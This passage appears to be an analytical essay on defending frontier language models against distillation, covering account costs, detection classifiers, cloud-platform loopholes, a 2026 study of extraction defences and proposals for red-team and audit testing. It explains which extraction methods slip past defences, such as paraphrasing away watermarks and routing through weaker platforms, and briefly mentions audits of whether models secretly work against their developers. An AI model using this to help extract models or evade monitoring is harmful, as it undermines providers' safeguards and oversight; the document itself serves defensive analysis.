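A provider that needs two hours to close an account could limit it to 200 attempts in that time with a cap of 100 an hour, which most new customers would rarely notice. If the classifier blocks 90% of those attempts, the account yields 20 exchanges. Charging 2 cents for each of the nine million blocked attempts would add another $180,000 to the extractor's costs.

The calculation is much less favourable to the defender when an extractor asks ordinary questions. An extractor that wants working code rather than hidden reasoning gives the classifiers little to detect, so $s$ is close to 1, the account may last for weeks, and the yield could be well above 667.

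The defence also fails when the extractor needs little data. An extractor that needs only 1,000 good traces can get them from 50 accounts for $2,500. The formula doesn't apply to stolen API keys or purchased conversations, because the extractor opens no accounts.

Stricter identity checks make mistaken bans more harmful to honest customers. Someone banned by mistake can open another account if accounts are free, but could be shut out permanently if each person may verify only once. Stricter checks therefore require more evidence before a ban and a real appeal afterwards, both of which slow down the bans that make the checks worthwhile. Temporary usage caps ease this conflict by giving the provider time to review an account before closing it.

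### The least protected route

All these figures are for a single route to the model. Suppose a million exchanges would cost an extractor $2.6 million through the provider's own API, but a cloud platform offers the same model, with accounts that cost one dollar each and are banned slowly. The same exchanges would cost about $101,500 there, so the extractor will use the cloud platform. Proxy networks already use both routes, so they could shift more traffic to the cheaper one with little effort.

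OpenAI argues for protecting all the routes on safety grounds. It says a student model that learns cyber skills from a frontier model can be deployed without comparable safeguards, and may then help with attacks that the frontier model would have refused. The danger is the same whether the data came from OpenAI's own website, a partner's servers or a competitor. OpenAI therefore wants AI developers, deployment partners and governments to coordinate more closely, according to Asianet Newsable. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI also warned that other systems with portable or replayable reasoning may face risks like those it found in its own.

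The argument is sound but limited, and the companies have commercial reasons to make it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* cites an estimate by US officials that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars in annual profit. The estimate comes from one anonymous source.

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI itself still had to extend its protections to partner-hosted models. Partner hosting makes these protections harder to set up. If the partner promises not to pass prompts to the developer, a classifier has to run inside the partner's system. Linking accounts is also harder, because each company sees only its own customers. The companies could find matches without exchanging customer lists by scrambling card or document numbers with a shared secret key and comparing the results.

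Partners also have weaker reasons to act, because a cloud platform earns money from an extractor's requests while most of the harm falls on the company that built the model. The Tribune reports that Anthropic wants cloud platforms to join the effort. A contract could make this binding by setting a minimum identity check, a maximum time before the platform limits a suspicious account, and a right to test both.

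A provider's contracts don't bind its rivals. The information that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share through the Frontier Model Forum can help each of them recognise an extraction campaign, but sharing it doesn't oblige the company with the weakest defences to improve them. An extractor that wants to train a good coding model may not care much whether it copies Claude, GPT or Gemini. Even if all three were equally hard to copy, it could train on the outputs of the best open model for free. A provider can therefore hope to protect only its lead over the best model that extractors can still learn from.

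### What published studies have tested

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test identity checks, usage caps, detection, protected reasoning and altered outputs together. *DistillGuard* compared only defences that alter outputs. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) listed formal assurance that defences work and research on combined attacks among the field's gaps.

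*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It covers ten defences, each tested on its own against several extraction methods. In the defence experiments, the teacher was a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the student had 7 billion, and the extractor sent 1,000 questions.

The results suggest that stacking defences may add less protection than expected, because several of them worked against the same attack and did little against another. They worked against QEDKS, which starts with a few seed questions and expands them through templates and follow-ups. Two of the three query detectors recognised its traffic, and anti-distillation sampling reduced its student's performance. One of the hidden signals in the teacher's answers also showed up most clearly in that student, and a test for recognising a model's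 descendants worked on it. The same defences did little against the simplest attack, which takes natural-looking questions from a fixed pool and trains on the answers. Only a method that rewrites the teacher's traces had a fairly consistent effect across attacks, and that effect was modest.

A provider that installed all of these would stop QEDKS several times over and leave the simple attack almost alone. Two defences that each stop 90% of extraction let through

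$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$$

if their failures are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same requests. The published results look closer to the second case.

Some of the failures may be due to the small scale. A student model trained on 1,000 watermarked answers is unlikely to pick up the watermark, and the experiments in which watermarks survived distillation used far more text. But 1,000 examples can be enough to teach a narrow skill, so a watermark that needs more would miss some extraction that matters.

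Liu and colleagues also had software rewrite the protected answers before training, which reduced the evidence from one watermark. Paraphrasing lowered the student's average accuracy from 58.1% to 56.1%, and translation into French and back lowered it to 48.6%. Similarity to the teacher's wording fell much further both times. They count the lost similarity as a setback for the attacker, but a lab that wants a capable model rather than an imitation of Claude would probably accept the paraphrased version.

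The number of exchanges an extractor collects can be a poor guide to what a student model has learned, which complicates judging defences by how much data they withhold. When the extractor's budget rose from 100 questions to 10,000, the students' accuracy barely changed with two methods and fell with two others. These students had already been through Meta's own training, and the tests covered fairly basic skills, so the result may not apply to long coding tasks.

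Anthropic's reported reduction of 90 to 99% in harvested reasoning is the closest thing to a test of a whole combination. The company could learn more than it has published, because it introduced the measures at different times. The rule against edits to earlier messages, for example, came more than three weeks before the charges for blocked requests. Anthropic could graph harvested tokens by day to see whether they fell after each step. It could also test the rule on edits by comparing new accounts with older, exempt ones, although extractors may have moved to the older accounts on purpose.

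### Testing the whole system

A better test would give a team of hired attackers a sum of money and ask them to train the best student they can. Libon and colleagues want every claim about a defence to specify the attacker's query budget, data budget and interface. For a whole system, a spending limit is more useful than a query limit because the attackers can decide whether to spend the money on accounts, prompts or a cloud platform with weaker checks. They shouldn't buy real black-market accounts, since that would finance the people the provider is trying to stop. The provider could issue test accounts at an assumed price instead.

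The attackers also need time to adapt. Libon and colleagues note that defences against manipulated images and against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) did well against fixed attacks but failed when attackers changed their methods. They recommend retesting whenever the interface changes, and setting a budget that reflects the attacker's next-best option, such as training a comparable model from scratch.

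Five defences can be combined in 32 ways, too many to test each with a full training run. Six runs would give most of the useful information: one with all five defences switched on, and five that each leave out one. If leaving out the selfie checks makes no difference to the attackers' result, the provider has good reason to stop asking for selfies.

Data collected per dollar is the simplest result to report. In the earlier example, where accounts cost $50, an extractor gets 5.7 exchanges per dollar if each account yields 667 exchanges, and about 0.4 if each yields 20. The count should include only examples that survive the extractor's own filtering. Otherwise, the provider will credit its defences with an effect on examples the extractor would have discarded anyway.

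That still leaves the question of what the data is worth. To answer it, the provider needs three students with the same starting model and the same later reinforcement learning. One trains on the best open data, another adds what the attackers managed to collect, and a third adds the unprotected outputs. If $A$ is each student's score, the share of the possible gain that the defences prevented is

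$$\frac{A_{\text{unprotected}} - A_{\text{leaked}}}{A_{\text{unprotected}} - A_{\text{open}}}.$$

Suppose the scores are 60% with open data, 68% with the leaked data and 70% with everything. The defences have prevented 2 of the 10 points of gain, or 20%, even if they withheld 99% of the data. These scores are invented, but in the s1 experiment, training on 1,000 selected examples worked about as well as training on 59,000, which suggests that defences could withhold most of the data and still prevent little of the gain. If the scores with open data and with everything are nearly the same, the provider has little to protect in that subject and could relax its defences there.

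The provider should measure the effect on legitimate customers separately, by reporting how many of their accounts had a serious interruption and how long it took to restore them. An average error rate isn't enough, because it can be low even when one developer's software triggers the same block all day. The provider should also count the work of adapting software to new restrictions, which false positive rates don't include.

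Successful appeals give only a minimum for the number of mistaken bans, because some wrongly banned people leave without appealing. Reviewing a random sample of bans gives a better estimate. If reviewers found no mistakes among 300 bans, they could say with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 1%. OpenAI takes action against at least thousands of accounts a week, so it would want a tighter limit. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviews with no mistakes found. The reviewers would also have to contact the account holders, because relying on the same logs as the provider could lead them to repeat its mistakes.

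### Who could check the results

KultureGeek notes that Anthropic's figures aren't an independent audit. OpenAI's success rates also come from its own tests. An outside auditor could estimate how much extraction goes unnoticed, which neither company's published numbers show. The auditor would open accounts that behave like an extractor's, without telling the detection team. If the team found 70 out of 100 within a week, it would probably be missing about 30% of similar activity. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the accounts imitate real extraction, so the auditor should copy several styles, including relaying customers' requests and collecting data slowly through many accounts.

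The arrangements for such an audit partly exist. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give deep access to its internal systems to Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that evaluate or study AI models. The assessments cover, among other subjects, whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect this. ITPro doesn't list distillation defences among the subjects, but they would fit, because OpenAI describes distillation as a way for dangerous capabilities to escape its safeguards and links the assessments to its promise of independent checks on safety controls.

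An auditor of these defences would need request logs, identity files and the reasons for bans, which are different records from those needed to study a model's behaviour. They contain customers' private data, so the auditor should work on the provider's premises and take away only totals. The public report could give the share of planted accounts that the team found, the three students' scores and the rate of wrongful bans. It would leave out the signals that triggered each detection, because extractors could use them to avoid being caught.
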